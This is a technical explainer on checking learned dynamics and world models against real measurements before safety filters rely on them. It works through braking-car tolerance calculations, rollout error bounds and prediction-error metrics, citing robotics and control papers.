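# Checking a learned dynamics model against real measurements before a safety system relies on it

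## What a learned dynamics model does in a safety system

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the action taken. Cars, aircraft and robot arms use such models because their safety devices have to act before harm occurs. An automatic brake must estimate how far the car will travel before it stops, and a system that pulls an aircraft out of a dive must estimate how much height the aircraft will lose while recovering. In a learned dynamics model, some or all of the function is fitted to recorded data instead of derived by an engineer. The data may contain few examples of the situations where safety depends most on the model, and the machine or its surroundings may change after the data is recorded. Engineers therefore have to compare a learned model's predictions with real measurements before they let a safety device rely on it.

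### From one step to a full stop

A car's automatic brake might wait until the last moment at which full braking still keeps the car clear of an obstacle. The state is the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and the action is the brake pressure. The model predicts the deceleration that a given pressure produces. The predicted speed after one time step, called a one-step prediction, is the current speed minus the predicted deceleration times the length of the step. For a car at 20 m/s with a predicted deceleration of 8 m/s², the predicted speed a tenth of a second later is 19.2 m/s.

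Predicting where the car will stop takes many steps. The software feeds the predicted speed and distance back into the model as the current state and repeats this until the speed reaches zero. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. It uses no measurements after the start, so any error in the deceleration recurs at every step, and the error in the stopping point grows with the length of the chain. A model can therefore seem nearly right over each tenth of a second and still predict the wrong stopping point.

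A textbook equation would be enough for this car if grip were constant, but grip varies with the tyres, the road surface and the load. An engineer can assume the worst grip everywhere, but then the car brakes far too early on a dry road. The alternative is to fit the deceleration to recordings. Some machines are harder to model by hand. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The arm had two cameras and its own position readings, which didn't show where the sweets were inside the bag. A hand-written model would have had to cover the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table together. Instead, they trained a model on 1,300 recorded runs, 1,000 of them with random motions.

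Learned models differ in how much physics they include. A purely physics-based model consists of fixed equations with a few measured constants, such as mass. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a hybrid model for a small quadrotor. Equations for a simple point mass supply the known part of the motion, and a statistical method, Gaussian process regression, fits the difference between the motion the equations predict and the motion the sensors record. The regression also returns an uncertainty for each state, which the researchers use to bound how far the real motion is likely to depart from the equations' prediction.

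A world model is a learned dynamics model that works on camera images or other rich observations, usually through a compressed internal state called the latent state. An encoder combines the newest observation with the model's last prediction to produce a latent state. A transition function then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. In one simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, the world model used a latent state of 544 numbers for a car with only three true state variables (two for position, one for heading). None of these numbers has to correspond to a position or an angle, so nobody can check such a state by reading it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that a physics simulator can carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned model depends on its data and on how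 well it generalises beyond them.

### Components that rely on the prediction

The safety component is the part of the system that relies on the dynamics model to prevent harm. The simplest version is a monitor that raises an alarm when the model predicts a failure, so the alarm can come before the failure happens. In another simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one run, the monitor classed the situation as beyond rescue at step 14, when the two blocks began to tip, and they had fallen completely by step 28.

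A safety filter lets a controller act freely and overrides only the actions it predicts to be unsafe. It has to look ahead because an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that sits between the main controller and the actuators and should change the requested input as little as safety permits. The main controller may be a person. The paper opens with an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft's automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the same arrangement to racing cars, which run so close to their physical limits that needless interventions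 hurt performance.

A planner with constraints uses the model earlier, while choosing what to do. It generates candidate motions and keeps only those whose predicted states satisfy the constraints. When the true dynamics are unknown, *SAD-Flower* (2025) uses a learned model for this and derives an upper limit on the gap between the predicted and true trajectories. The limit depends on the model's largest one-step error and on its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the model can magnify a small difference between two starting states. A designer can then shrink the permitted region by a margin that allows for the gap. Planners especially need this margin because a search over many candidates tends to favour those with overly optimistic predictions. Wang and colleagues also note this problem.

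### The safety value

Many monitors and filters summarize the safety of each state with one number, the safety value. Let l(s) be the margin in state s, for instance the distance to the obstacle, with negative numbers for failure. The safety value is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it takes the actions that make this minimum as large as possible. It is negative if failure is unavoidable.

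For the braking car the result comes out by hand. The best action is full braking, and the margin is smallest when the car stands still. With distance d, speed v and a constant deceleration a,

V = d − v²/(2a).

A positive V means that the car can stop in time. A negative V means that it will crash however hard it brakes, even though it has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same case in units where a is 1, and give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour for negative V. The model predicts the deceleration a, and if that prediction is too high, V is too high at every speed above zero.

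Most systems have no such formula. Their safety value has to satisfy an equation that refers to itself,

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where a now stands for an action and f is the dynamics model. The value of a state is the lower of two numbers: its present margin, and the value of the best next state that the model predicts. Nakamura and colleagues solve a version of this approximately by reinforcement learning, with all the trial and error taking place inside the world model, and they learn the margin as well, from images that carry the label safe or failed. Their simulated car allowed a comparison with the exact answer. The learned value reached 0.984 on a score that combines both kinds of misclassification (1 is perfect), against 0.987 for a version that had the true state. From 250 starting states in which a perfect controller could stay safe, the learned policy kept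 the car safe in 240. A world model can evidently support a good safety value when its training data cover the task, as they did here.

The filter lets the controller's action through if the value of the predicted next state is above a cutoff. Otherwise, it substitutes the best safe action. In theory the cutoff is zero, but practitioners often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real arm.

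Some filters simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, from the current state each time they make a decision, instead of using a stored value. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this approach is easier to adapt when the model changes, because an engineer only has to update the simulation, but the forecast is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

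### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the usual way to build a machine around an untrusted controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that often does little more than stop the machine, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the runtime layer of its assurance scheme.

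Nesti and colleagues tested a neural network controller, backed by a monitor and a safe controller, on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The neural network ran under Linux, and the monitor and safe controller ran in an isolated part of the same chip. For the pendulum, the monitor switched to the safe controller at the edge of the region from which that controller could still recover. They estimated this region from the physics of the system. Equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write for a rover, so they instead set simple limits on its speed and distance to obstacles.

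In this design, all learned components are on the untrusted side. If the monitor uses a learned dynamics model, that separation is lost, because the switch to the safe controller now depends on the kind of component the architecture is meant to contain. An error in the model could then make the switch happen too late, even if the safe controller itself is flawless.

### Checking the machine and checking the model

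A gap between prediction and measurement can be evidence that the machine is failing or that the model is wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the gap to detect machine failures. They trained a world model only on recordings of normal operation, including recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. If the model's predictions don't match what the cameras record, or if its uncertainty rises, they conclude that the robot is failing.

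Before a safety component relies on a model, the model should be tested against real measurements, which are treated as correct. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds on a method of this kind called ModelPlex, which starts from a mathematical model with a safety proof and derives a test of whether the model allows the change from one measurement to the next. If the model doesn't allow the change, the proof no longer applies to the machine. The tests assume exact real-number arithmetic, which onboard computers cannot do. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a tool, VeriPhy, that turns these tests into machine code with a chain of proofs.

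The numbers alone do not show how to interpret a rise in a learned model's uncertainty. When Ward and colleagues halved the friction of an object in a simulated pushing task, the model's uncertainty generally rose, and they classed such runs as anomalies. An engineer whose safety filter used that model could take the same rise as a sign that the model no longer fitted the task. Both readings would be correct, but the first would lead to inspecting the robot and the second to no longer relying on the predictions. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a breach of a known platform limit, an unusually large jump between samples and a disagreement with a learned model, each of which supports a different conclusion.

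### A guarantee holds only while the model does

All the safety calculations above assume that the model is correct. Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. More computation does not help, since an exact solution for the wrong dynamics is still wrong. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the problem by turning on a fan beside their quadrotor, which had not flown in that disturbance before. A safety policy that already allowed for bounded disturbances could still let it hit the ground. When the system continually checked the model against measurements, the quadrotor stayed out of the region where the model had become doubtful.

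Model errors can make a safety filter too restrictive or too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data in which the car never turned right, and the resulting filter restricted the car unnecessarily by classing states as unsafe if only a right turn could save it. A filter that is too permissive can allow collisions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that increased the car's speed by half. The existing filters they tested responded too weakly, and the car hit the obstacle.

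As a precaution, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter only on states where the model seems reliable. On a simulated cart with a pole, the model's one-step error was below 0.01 for every state and action evaluated in that region. The comparison used the true next state from the simulator, which a machine in the field would have to get from its sensors.

### Predict, measure, compare, decide

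The check runs in a loop. In the braking car, the software stores the speed the model predicts for a tenth of a second later. When that moment comes, it compares the prediction with the measured speed. The difference between the predicted state and the state then measured or inferred is the prediction error. The software then applies a rule to recent errors to decide whether to rely on the model as before, rely on it less or stop relying on it.

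Cao and Bansal run the same loop on latent states. The encoder infers the current latent state from the new camera image, and the error is the distance between this state and the predicted one. The filter uses its record of past errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It then acts on the lowest safety value it can find within that radius, whereas an ordinary filter uses the value at the prediction itself. Large errors therefore make the filter intervene sooner, while small ones barely change its behaviour. The error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle. With the extra search, each cycle takes about 40 milliseconds on a real robot arm, compared with 18 for a plain filter, which is still fast enough for a controller running 15 times a second.

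The loop tests the model only on actions that the machine takes. A car in ordinary traffic produces plenty of evidence about gentle braking, but the automatic brake depends on the prediction for full braking, which the car may not have used for months. The evidence also arrives late. Software can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuators, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* notes, but a discrepancy in the motion shows up only after the motion has happened. The comparison therefore protects the car only if it reveals the error while the car still has enough road to stop.

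## Working out how much model error the safety system can bear

The tolerance is the largest model error at which the safety component still prevents harm. It depends on how the component uses the model's prediction and how much margin for error it leaves. The model's average accuracy on a test set reflects neither, so engineers have to work out the tolerance from the safety component itself.

### The tolerance of the braking car

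The car travels at 20 m/s and the model predicts 8 m/s² under full braking, so the predicted stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. With the 5 m margin, the brake engages when the obstacle is 30 m away. The car stays clear as long as it really stops within those 30 m, which takes a deceleration of at least

20²/(2 × 30) = 6.67 m/s².

The model may therefore overestimate the deceleration by up to 1.33 m/s². The software compares speeds every 0.1 s, so this tolerance is 0.133 m/s per step. If the real deceleration is 6 m/s², the error is 0.2 m/s per step, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h), even though the error per step is small compared with a speed of 20 m/s.

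An error in the other direction does not cause a collision. If the car really brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 m, with 10 m to spare. With a correct model, braking could have started when the obstacle was 25 m away, so the driver gets a hard stop earlier than necessary. The safety tolerance therefore only needs to limit how much the model overestimates braking.

The average error doesn't show this difference. Suppose a cautious model always predicts braking of 8 m/s² when the car brakes at 10. A more accurate model is right in 99 emergency stops out of 100, but in the remaining one it predicts 8 m/s² and the car brakes at only 6. The cautious model's average error is 2 m/s², a hundred times the accurate model's 0.02 m/s², yet only the accurate model causes collisions, at a rate of one in every 100 stops.

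The tolerance also changes with speed, even if the prediction of 8 m/s² and the 5 m margin stay the same:

| Speed | Brake engages at | Lowest safe deceleration | Tolerance | Tolerance per 0.1 s step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.25 m | 4.44 m/s² | 3.56 m/s² | 0.356 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 6.67 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² | 0.133 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 61.25 m | 7.35 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² | 0.065 m/s |

Stopping takes longer at high speed, so the same error in the deceleration uses up more of the margin. To tolerate an error of 1.33 m/s² at 30 m/s as well, the brake would need a margin of 11.25 m.

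All these figures assume that the whole margin is available for model error. If the brakes take 0.1 s to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m before it begins to slow down. The remaining 3 m of margin allow for an error of only 0.86 m/s².

### How a one-step error grows over a rollout

The software measures the error over one step, but the brake relies on a prediction of the whole stop. If the car actually decelerates at 6.67 m/s², the predicted speed is 0.133 m/s too low after one step and 3.33 m/s too low after 25 steps, when the predicted speed reaches zero. By then the real car has travelled 4.17 m further than predicted, and it needs another 0.83 m to stop. Together these use up exactly the 5 m margin.

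The speed error grows steadily here because each step adds the same amount. In other systems, an error at one step also increases the error added at the next. If a model places a balancing pole slightly too far to one side, it predicts too strong a pull from gravity at the next step, and the predicted pole falls away from the real one faster and faster.

A general bound has to cover both effects. Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, or largest amplification factor. Suppose that the predicted and real states are a distance e apart after some number of steps. At the next step the model makes a new error of at most ε. It also starts from the wrong state, which contributes at most L × e. The new distance is therefore at most ε + L × e. Starting from zero, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three.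 After H steps it is

ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Hε if L is 1.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the bound is 0.20 for L = 1 and 0.57 for L = 1.1. For L = 1.5 it is 66, too large for almost any use. If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step, and for L = 0.9 the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout is. An engineer can also work backwards from the error the safety component can tolerate. If that is 0.5 after 20 steps, the one-step error can be at most 0.025 when L is 1, but only 0.0087 when L is 1.1.

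This bound is safe to use wherever ε and L are correct, but it is often far too loose. It combines the worst one-step error anywhere with the worst amplification anywhere, although the two may occur in different states. It also assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, whereas real errors partly cancel. It ignores the sign of the error, so for the braking car it counts underestimates that do no harm. For neural networks, L is also hard to find. A common estimate multiplies the largest amplification of each layer, and the product can be many times the true value. How fast rollout error grows in practice has to be measured.

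Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call uncertainty estimates based on Lipschitz constants potentially "prohibitively large" and make use of feedback instead. Their safety filter plans a backup trajectory at every step, and a controller could correct part of any deviation from that plan as new measurements arrive. The filter makes the constraints stricter for later steps of the plan, but by less and less each time. If a constraint normally allows values up to 1, the deduction at step i is

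c(1 − r^i)/(1 − r),

where c sets the size of the deduction and r, which is below 1, is the factor by which feedback can shrink a deviation in one step. With c = 0.02 and r = 0.9, the deduction is 0.18 at step 20 and can never exceed 0.2.

How much this helps depends on the machine. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. They used a value of r close to 0.995, which gives a deduction of 0.38 at the end of a 20-step plan, compared with 0.40 without feedback correction. The pendulum still reached the top after eight attempts and broke no constraints, although the initial data covered only positions near the bottom. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the constraints.

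The theorem behind this filter guarantees that some permissible model error exists for every choice of c, but engineers still have to find its value. The paper suggests doing this by simulation. The engineer draws many starting states and many plausible versions of the dynamics, runs the filter on each combination, and reduces the permitted error until every run satisfies the stricter constraints. This method is practical and avoids the general bound, but the plausible versions come from the model's own probability distribution. If the real machine lies outside that distribution, none of the simulations will resemble it.

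### A one-sided margin for blood glucose

The one-sided tolerance can also be stated as a probability, as in this medical example. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies software that recommends insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, the clinical limit for low glucose. The paper's safety filter, called a shield, uses a learned model to predict glucose up to two hours ahead for each of the most likely recommendations. It penalizes any whose predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL.

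The 10 mg/dL between the two numbers is the margin for model error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction is never more than 10 mg/dL too high during the two hours. If the lowest predicted value for a recommendation is 80 or more, the lowest real value is at least 80 − 10 = 70, with probability at least 1 − α. This is the whole proof of the theorem. Predictions that are too low do not affect the guarantee.

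Glucose above 180 mg/dL is also harmful, and there the dangerous error is a prediction that is too low. Kwon and colleagues give a matching theorem for this case, with a stricter upper threshold and the inequality reversed. A system with both a lower and an upper limit therefore has two one-sided tolerances.

Kwon and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within the assumed limit. They set this limit at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the model's root-mean-square error (a kind of average) of 4.42 mg/dL. A rough calculation shows that this choice does not by itself give a value for α. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero with a spread of 4.42 mg/dL, a single prediction would be more than 10 mg/dL too high in about 1.2% of cases. But each forecast contains 24 predictions, and all of them have to stay within the limit. The chance that at least one does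 not could be from 1.2% to 28%, depending on how strongly the errors within a forecast are correlated.

The shield in use also differs from the one in the theorem. It makes risky recommendations less likely but does not rule them out, and it covers only the recommendations it has screened. The predictive check is off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact there. The theorem's guarantee does not apply in that range, where a patient is already near or below the limit.

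In simulation, the shield was still useful. Kwon and colleagues trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms on one patient per group and tested them on patients with different physiology. For seven of the eight, the share of time in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. In type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield raised that share by 14.15 points for one of the stronger algorithms and by 13.54 for another. The benefit was less consistent without a pump. For one algorithm, time in range rose by 4.46 points, but glucose also became more variable. These outcomes are evidence that the predictions were good enough to help, but they don't measure how often a prediction was more than 10 mg/dL too high, which the guarantee depends on.

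### Margins proportional to the model error

For the car and the shield, the margin came first and the tolerance followed from it. Designers can instead calculate the margin from the error they expect. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, do this for a filter that learns a linear model while the machine is running. They subtract a margin from each safety limit so that the next state is safe with a chosen probability. One part of the margin covers the learned model's error, and the other covers random disturbances.

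The model part shrinks towards zero as more data are collected, if the state and input vary in every direction in the data. It grows with the size of the state and the input, because the model multiplies both by coefficients that may be wrong. If a car's recordings contain only gentle braking, both problems arise in an emergency stop, because the input is then larger than any in the data.

The part of the margin that covers disturbances remains no matter how much data the filter collects, and it can be very cautious. For a system with two state variables and a permitted failure probability of 1%, it is 20 standard deviations of the disturbance, which would leave the filter little room to tolerate anything else. This part is so large because the formula uses only an upper limit on the variance. About 3.3 standard deviations would be enough for the Gaussian noise that the paper assumes. Farokhi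 and colleagues reduce the excess in a later version of the filter by estimating the noise from data.

World models complicate the calculation, because the filter works on latent states while the harm happens in the real world. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent model's error by comparing two ways of computing the next latent state. In the first, the real system takes a step and the encoder converts the result. In the second, the encoder converts the current state and the latent model takes the step. The error γ is the largest distance between the two results over a chosen set of real states.

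Their guarantee uses a barrier function, which assigns each latent state a number that must not fall below zero. The safety value can serve as this function. Suppose that the barrier function changes by at most K for each unit of distance in the latent space. If the filter allows an action only when the predicted next state has a value of at least m, the real next state has a value of at least m − Kγ, which is not below zero as long as m is at least Kγ. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, likewise interpret the result to mean that the required margin doubles if the latent model's error doubles.

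The braking car illustrates the proportional rule. Its stopping distance changes by at most 4.5 m for each m/s² of deceleration between 6.67 and 8 m/s². For an error of 1.33 m/s², the rule gives a margin of 4.5 × 1.33 = 6 m, while the exact calculation gives 5 m. The rule's margin is safe but larger than necessary because it applies the steepest slope to the whole range.

Lutkus and colleagues find a similar effect when the aim is to bring a system to rest at a target. Their function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. With a perfect model, V shrinks at a rate of at least ρV. Model error lowers this guaranteed rate by Kγ, where K is now the largest slope of V. The system is therefore guaranteed to approach the target only while V is above Kγ/ρ. A controller that corrects deviations twice as fast can tolerate twice the model error for the same final accuracy.

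A latent error can't be judged on its own, because its size depends on the scale of the latent numbers. If an engineer multiplies all the latent numbers by ten, γ becomes ten times larger and K ten times smaller, and the required margin stays the same. A world model with an error of 0.5 may therefore be safer than one with an error of 0.05. γ is the maximum error over all states in the chosen set, but a test can cover only some of them. The largest error found in a test is a lower limit on γ, so a margin based on it may be too small.

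Even an error-free latent model may need a margin. Mootz and colleagues describe a quantity called the fiber defect, which measures how much safety can differ between real states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. If an encoder registers the car's speed but discards the distance to the obstacle, the latent model could predict every future latent state perfectly, but the filter could not distinguish an obstacle at 30 m from one at 20 m. At 20 m/s, the car has 5 m to spare in the first case and 5 m too little in the second, so the filter would need an additional margin of 10 m.

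### Why some systems tolerate more error than others

The calculations so far suggest that safety depends sharply on model error, but some experiments find only a gentle decline. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, tested a safety filter on a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. They learned the barrier function directly from 1,500 recorded runs with random steering. The filter uses a separate learned dynamics model only while driving, to calculate how each steering action would change the barrier value. To vary the model's accuracy, they stopped its training early:

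| Dynamics model in the filter | Mean prediction error | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamics | 0 | 99.52% |
| Fully trained | 0.0148 | 98.28% |
| Half the training | 0.0293 | 97.03% |
| A quarter of the training | 0.0446 | 96.32% |

The error tripled between the fully trained model and the worst one, while the share of safe runs fell by about two percentage points. Tayal and colleagues call this reduction modest, but it means that unsafe runs more than doubled, from 1.72% to 3.68%. With exact dynamics, 0.48% of runs were unsafe. These rates might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that bumps into shelves, but not for a car's emergency brake.

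Part of the gentle slope comes from averaging over many situations. The runs began from randomly chosen states, many of which would hardly have required the filter. The braking car would produce a similar curve if its tests mixed different speeds. An overestimate of 1 m/s² causes a collision at 30 m/s but not at 20 or 10, while an overestimate of 2 m/s² also causes one at 20 m/s. The overall rate therefore declines gradually even though each situation has a sharp limit. The mean prediction error has the same weakness, because Tayal and colleagues computed it over randomly sampled states and actions, most of which may not have been close to the obstacle.

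The two systems also differ in how much they can still correct. Feedback makes a system tolerant of model error only while the controller can still make a stronger correction. The simulated vehicle measures its state every 0.01 s, and if it has turned too little, it can often turn more at the next step. The automatic brake applies full pressure from the start, so if the car slows down less than predicted, the software will detect this within a few steps but cannot brake harder.

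The effect of model error also depends on where the design uses the model. When Tayal and colleagues trained the barrier function itself with a learned dynamics model, only 94.64% of runs were safe, a lower share than with the least accurate model in the table, which the filter used only during driving. An error during training can misplace the boundary of the safe region, which the filter then relies on in every run, whereas an error during driving affects one decision and the next measurement limits the damage.

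Finally, persistent errors do more harm than varying ones. Tayal and colleagues also added random noise to the steering commands, up to 20% of the possible range, and the share of safe runs fell only from 98.28% to 97.94%. They take this as evidence that the filter tolerates inaccurate dynamics. But the noise averaged zero, so much of it cancelled out from step to step. Over 100 steps, independent random errors typically add up to about ten times the size of one error, while a constant error adds up to a hundred times its size. Worn tyres or a heavy load would weaken braking at every step, so a test with random noise provides little evidence about their effect.

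When a system has no simple formula for its tolerance, engineers therefore need to simulate constant errors in the harmful direction and increase them until the safety component fails. They have to repeat this for each kind of situation in which the component must work, because an average would hide the worst case. For the brake, this means lowering the real deceleration at every speed the car can reach. If the car also travels at 30 m/s, a limit of 0.133 m/s per step is twice what the brake can tolerate at that speed, so the brake needs either a stricter limit at all speeds or one that depends on speed.

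## Measuring prediction error against real states

At 20 m/s the braking car tolerates a model error of 0.133 m/s per step, so the measurement has to resolve errors smaller than that. Besides predicting and subtracting, the software has to log each state and action with its time, match each prediction with the measurement for the same moment, put the different parts of the state on a common scale, and summarise the errors over a window of recent data. Each of these tasks involves choices, some of which can make an inaccurate model look accurate.

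### Logging and alignment

The log has to contain the quantity that the model takes as its input. If that is the actual brake pressure, the log needs the measured pressure rather than the requested pressure, because the brakes may not have reached the requested pressure. A check that uses measured pressure cannot detect a weak brake pump, so the pump needs a separate check. Time stamps should record when the sensor took the reading, because the message reaches the computer after a delay that varies.

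Sensors also run at different rates. Goblirsch, Ruhland and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, used data from a racing car whose sensors took 100, 500 or 800 readings a second. They smoothed each signal over windows of 0.3 to 0.6 s, removed constant offsets and resampled everything to 100 readings a second. They also filtered out gear shifts, which twist the axle and cause spikes in the wheel-speed signal. Smoothing over windows this long is fine for fitting a tyre model after the race, but in a live check it would blur the first half second of an emergency stop.

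A small timing misalignment between the log and the model's predictions can produce an apparent error much larger than the model's real one. Suppose the speed readings in the braking car's log are 0.1 s old. When full braking begins, the model predicts a drop of 0.8 m/s in the first step, but the log shows no drop. The apparent error is six times the tolerance, even if the model is perfect. An engineer can find such a lag by shifting one signal against the other until they fit best, but the shift must remove only the delay from the sensors and the log. The brakes' response time uses up part of the 5 m margin, so removing that delay too would hide a real error.

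Actions can be misaligned too. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt a published world model for a simulated dot that moves between two rooms. The model predicts five frames ahead at a time and needs all five actions in between, but his first version gave it only one. The movement implied by that one action was typically wrong by 25.6 units, although the dot moved only about 13 units over the whole interval. In other runs, a layer that rescales values inside the network inflated the error on test data by a factor of up to 300, while the training error was steady or falling. A sudden large error is therefore a reason to inspect the measuring code before attributing the error to the model.

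### Signs, scales and averages

For the brake, it helps to subtract the predicted speed from the measured speed. A positive error then means the car is going faster than predicted, which is the dangerous direction.

Even a perfect model produces some error, because the readings contain noise. In *L4acados*, Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024) train a correction to a physics model on this kind of difference, the next measured state minus the prediction from the current one, and they write it as the true model error plus noise. If each speed reading has random noise of 0.05 m/s, the noise in the starting and final speeds together contributes about 0.07 m/s to the error, half the braking car's tolerance.

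This noise averages out if the errors keep their signs. If the software averages absolute errors instead, even a perfect model shows an error of about 0.056 m/s, no matter how many measurements are averaged. But signed averages can hide real errors, because a car that brakes better than predicted on dry patches and worse on wet ones can have an average error of zero. The software can also count errors in the safe direction as zero before averaging. This prevents the errors on dry patches from cancelling those on wet ones, though some noise stays in the average.

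The mean squared error, the usual score for learned models, mixes different faults. *LeHami* (2026) splits it with a standard formula:

MSE = (μ̂ − μ)² + (σ̂ − rσ)² + (1 − r²)σ².

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, μ̂ and σ̂ are those of the predictions, and r is their correlation. The first term measures a constant offset, the second a wrong spread, and the third a loss of correlation. In a test with a simulated mass on a spring, the predictions of two comparison models had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the truth but varied too little. The low variation accounted for 79% and 83% of their error in position. A braking model with the same fault might predict 7 m/s² on every road when the real values run from 6 to 8. It would overestimate braking on every wet road even though its offset is zero.

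Averaging over time can hide errors in rare but important manoeuvres. Suppose the log covers 1,000 steps, of which 20 are full braking with an error of 0.2 m/s and the rest have no error. The mean error is 0.004 m/s, far below the tolerance, and the 95th percentile is zero because full braking makes up only 2% of the data. The maximum of 0.2 m/s does show the braking error, but a single faulty reading can also produce a large maximum. Grouping the data by manoeuvre and then taking a high percentile within each group is safer.

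A longer window averages out more noise but takes longer to show a change. If the road turns out to be wet during an emergency stop, each new step adds an error of 0.2 m/s to a window that so far contains only zeros. The average over ten steps passes 0.133 m/s after 0.7 s. The average over 50 steps passes it after 3.4 s, but the car hits the obstacle after 2.3 s. A long window is still useful for slow changes such as tyre wear, so a system can run both.

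When the state has several parts, their errors need a common scale. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) normalises each part to a range from 0 to 1, so that positions and velocities count equally. This works for comparing models across machines, but it can make an unsafe error look small. For a car with a top speed of 40 m/s, an error of 0.2 m/s becomes 0.5%, even though it is 1.5 times what the brake can tolerate. Dividing each error by its tolerance shows this directly. It also sets the weights, since a part of the state that hardly affects safety has a large tolerance and counts for little. Where nobody has worked out the tolerances, engineers can divide by the expected spread of the errors instead, which leads to the normalised squared error.

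### One step or many

One-step errors are easy to collect because every new measurement supplies one. Each prediction also starts from a real state, so errors cannot accumulate. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) uses one-step errors for this reason to compare vehicle models. But a small error in one step is hard to tell from noise. If the braking model is wrong by 1.33 m/s², the error after one 0.1 s step is 0.133 m/s, about twice the noise of 0.07 m/s. Over ten steps the error grows to 1.33 m/s, nineteen times the noise, which does not grow because it comes only from the first and last readings. The ten-step test needs a full second of hard braking before it gives its first result.

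In this simple case, the ten signed one-step errors add up to the ten-step error, because each reading in between is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels out. In most learned models the errors interact, so only a rollout can measure the error over several steps. In a rollout, the software starts the model from a logged state, feeds it the logged actions and compares each predicted state with the measured one.

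Lambert and colleagues first measured how rollout errors grow in simulated systems, where they could set the factor by which a deviation shrinks or grows at each step. When the factor was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As the factor approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors became too large to plot. This agrees with the theoretical bound, which *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) also derives for latent states. More noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. The system's behaviour affected the error more than the type of model or the details of its training did.

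In their tests on the simplest systems, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks, though it would be useless for control. A model's error therefore needs to be compared with that of a trivial prediction. Singh divides the model's error by the error of predicting that nothing changes, so a model is worth having only if the ratio is below 1. For the published version of his world model, the ratio was 0.41 with the correct image scaling and 5.1 with the wrong one. Predicting no change is nearly perfect for a car at constant speed, so data from cruising is almost useless for checking a braking model.

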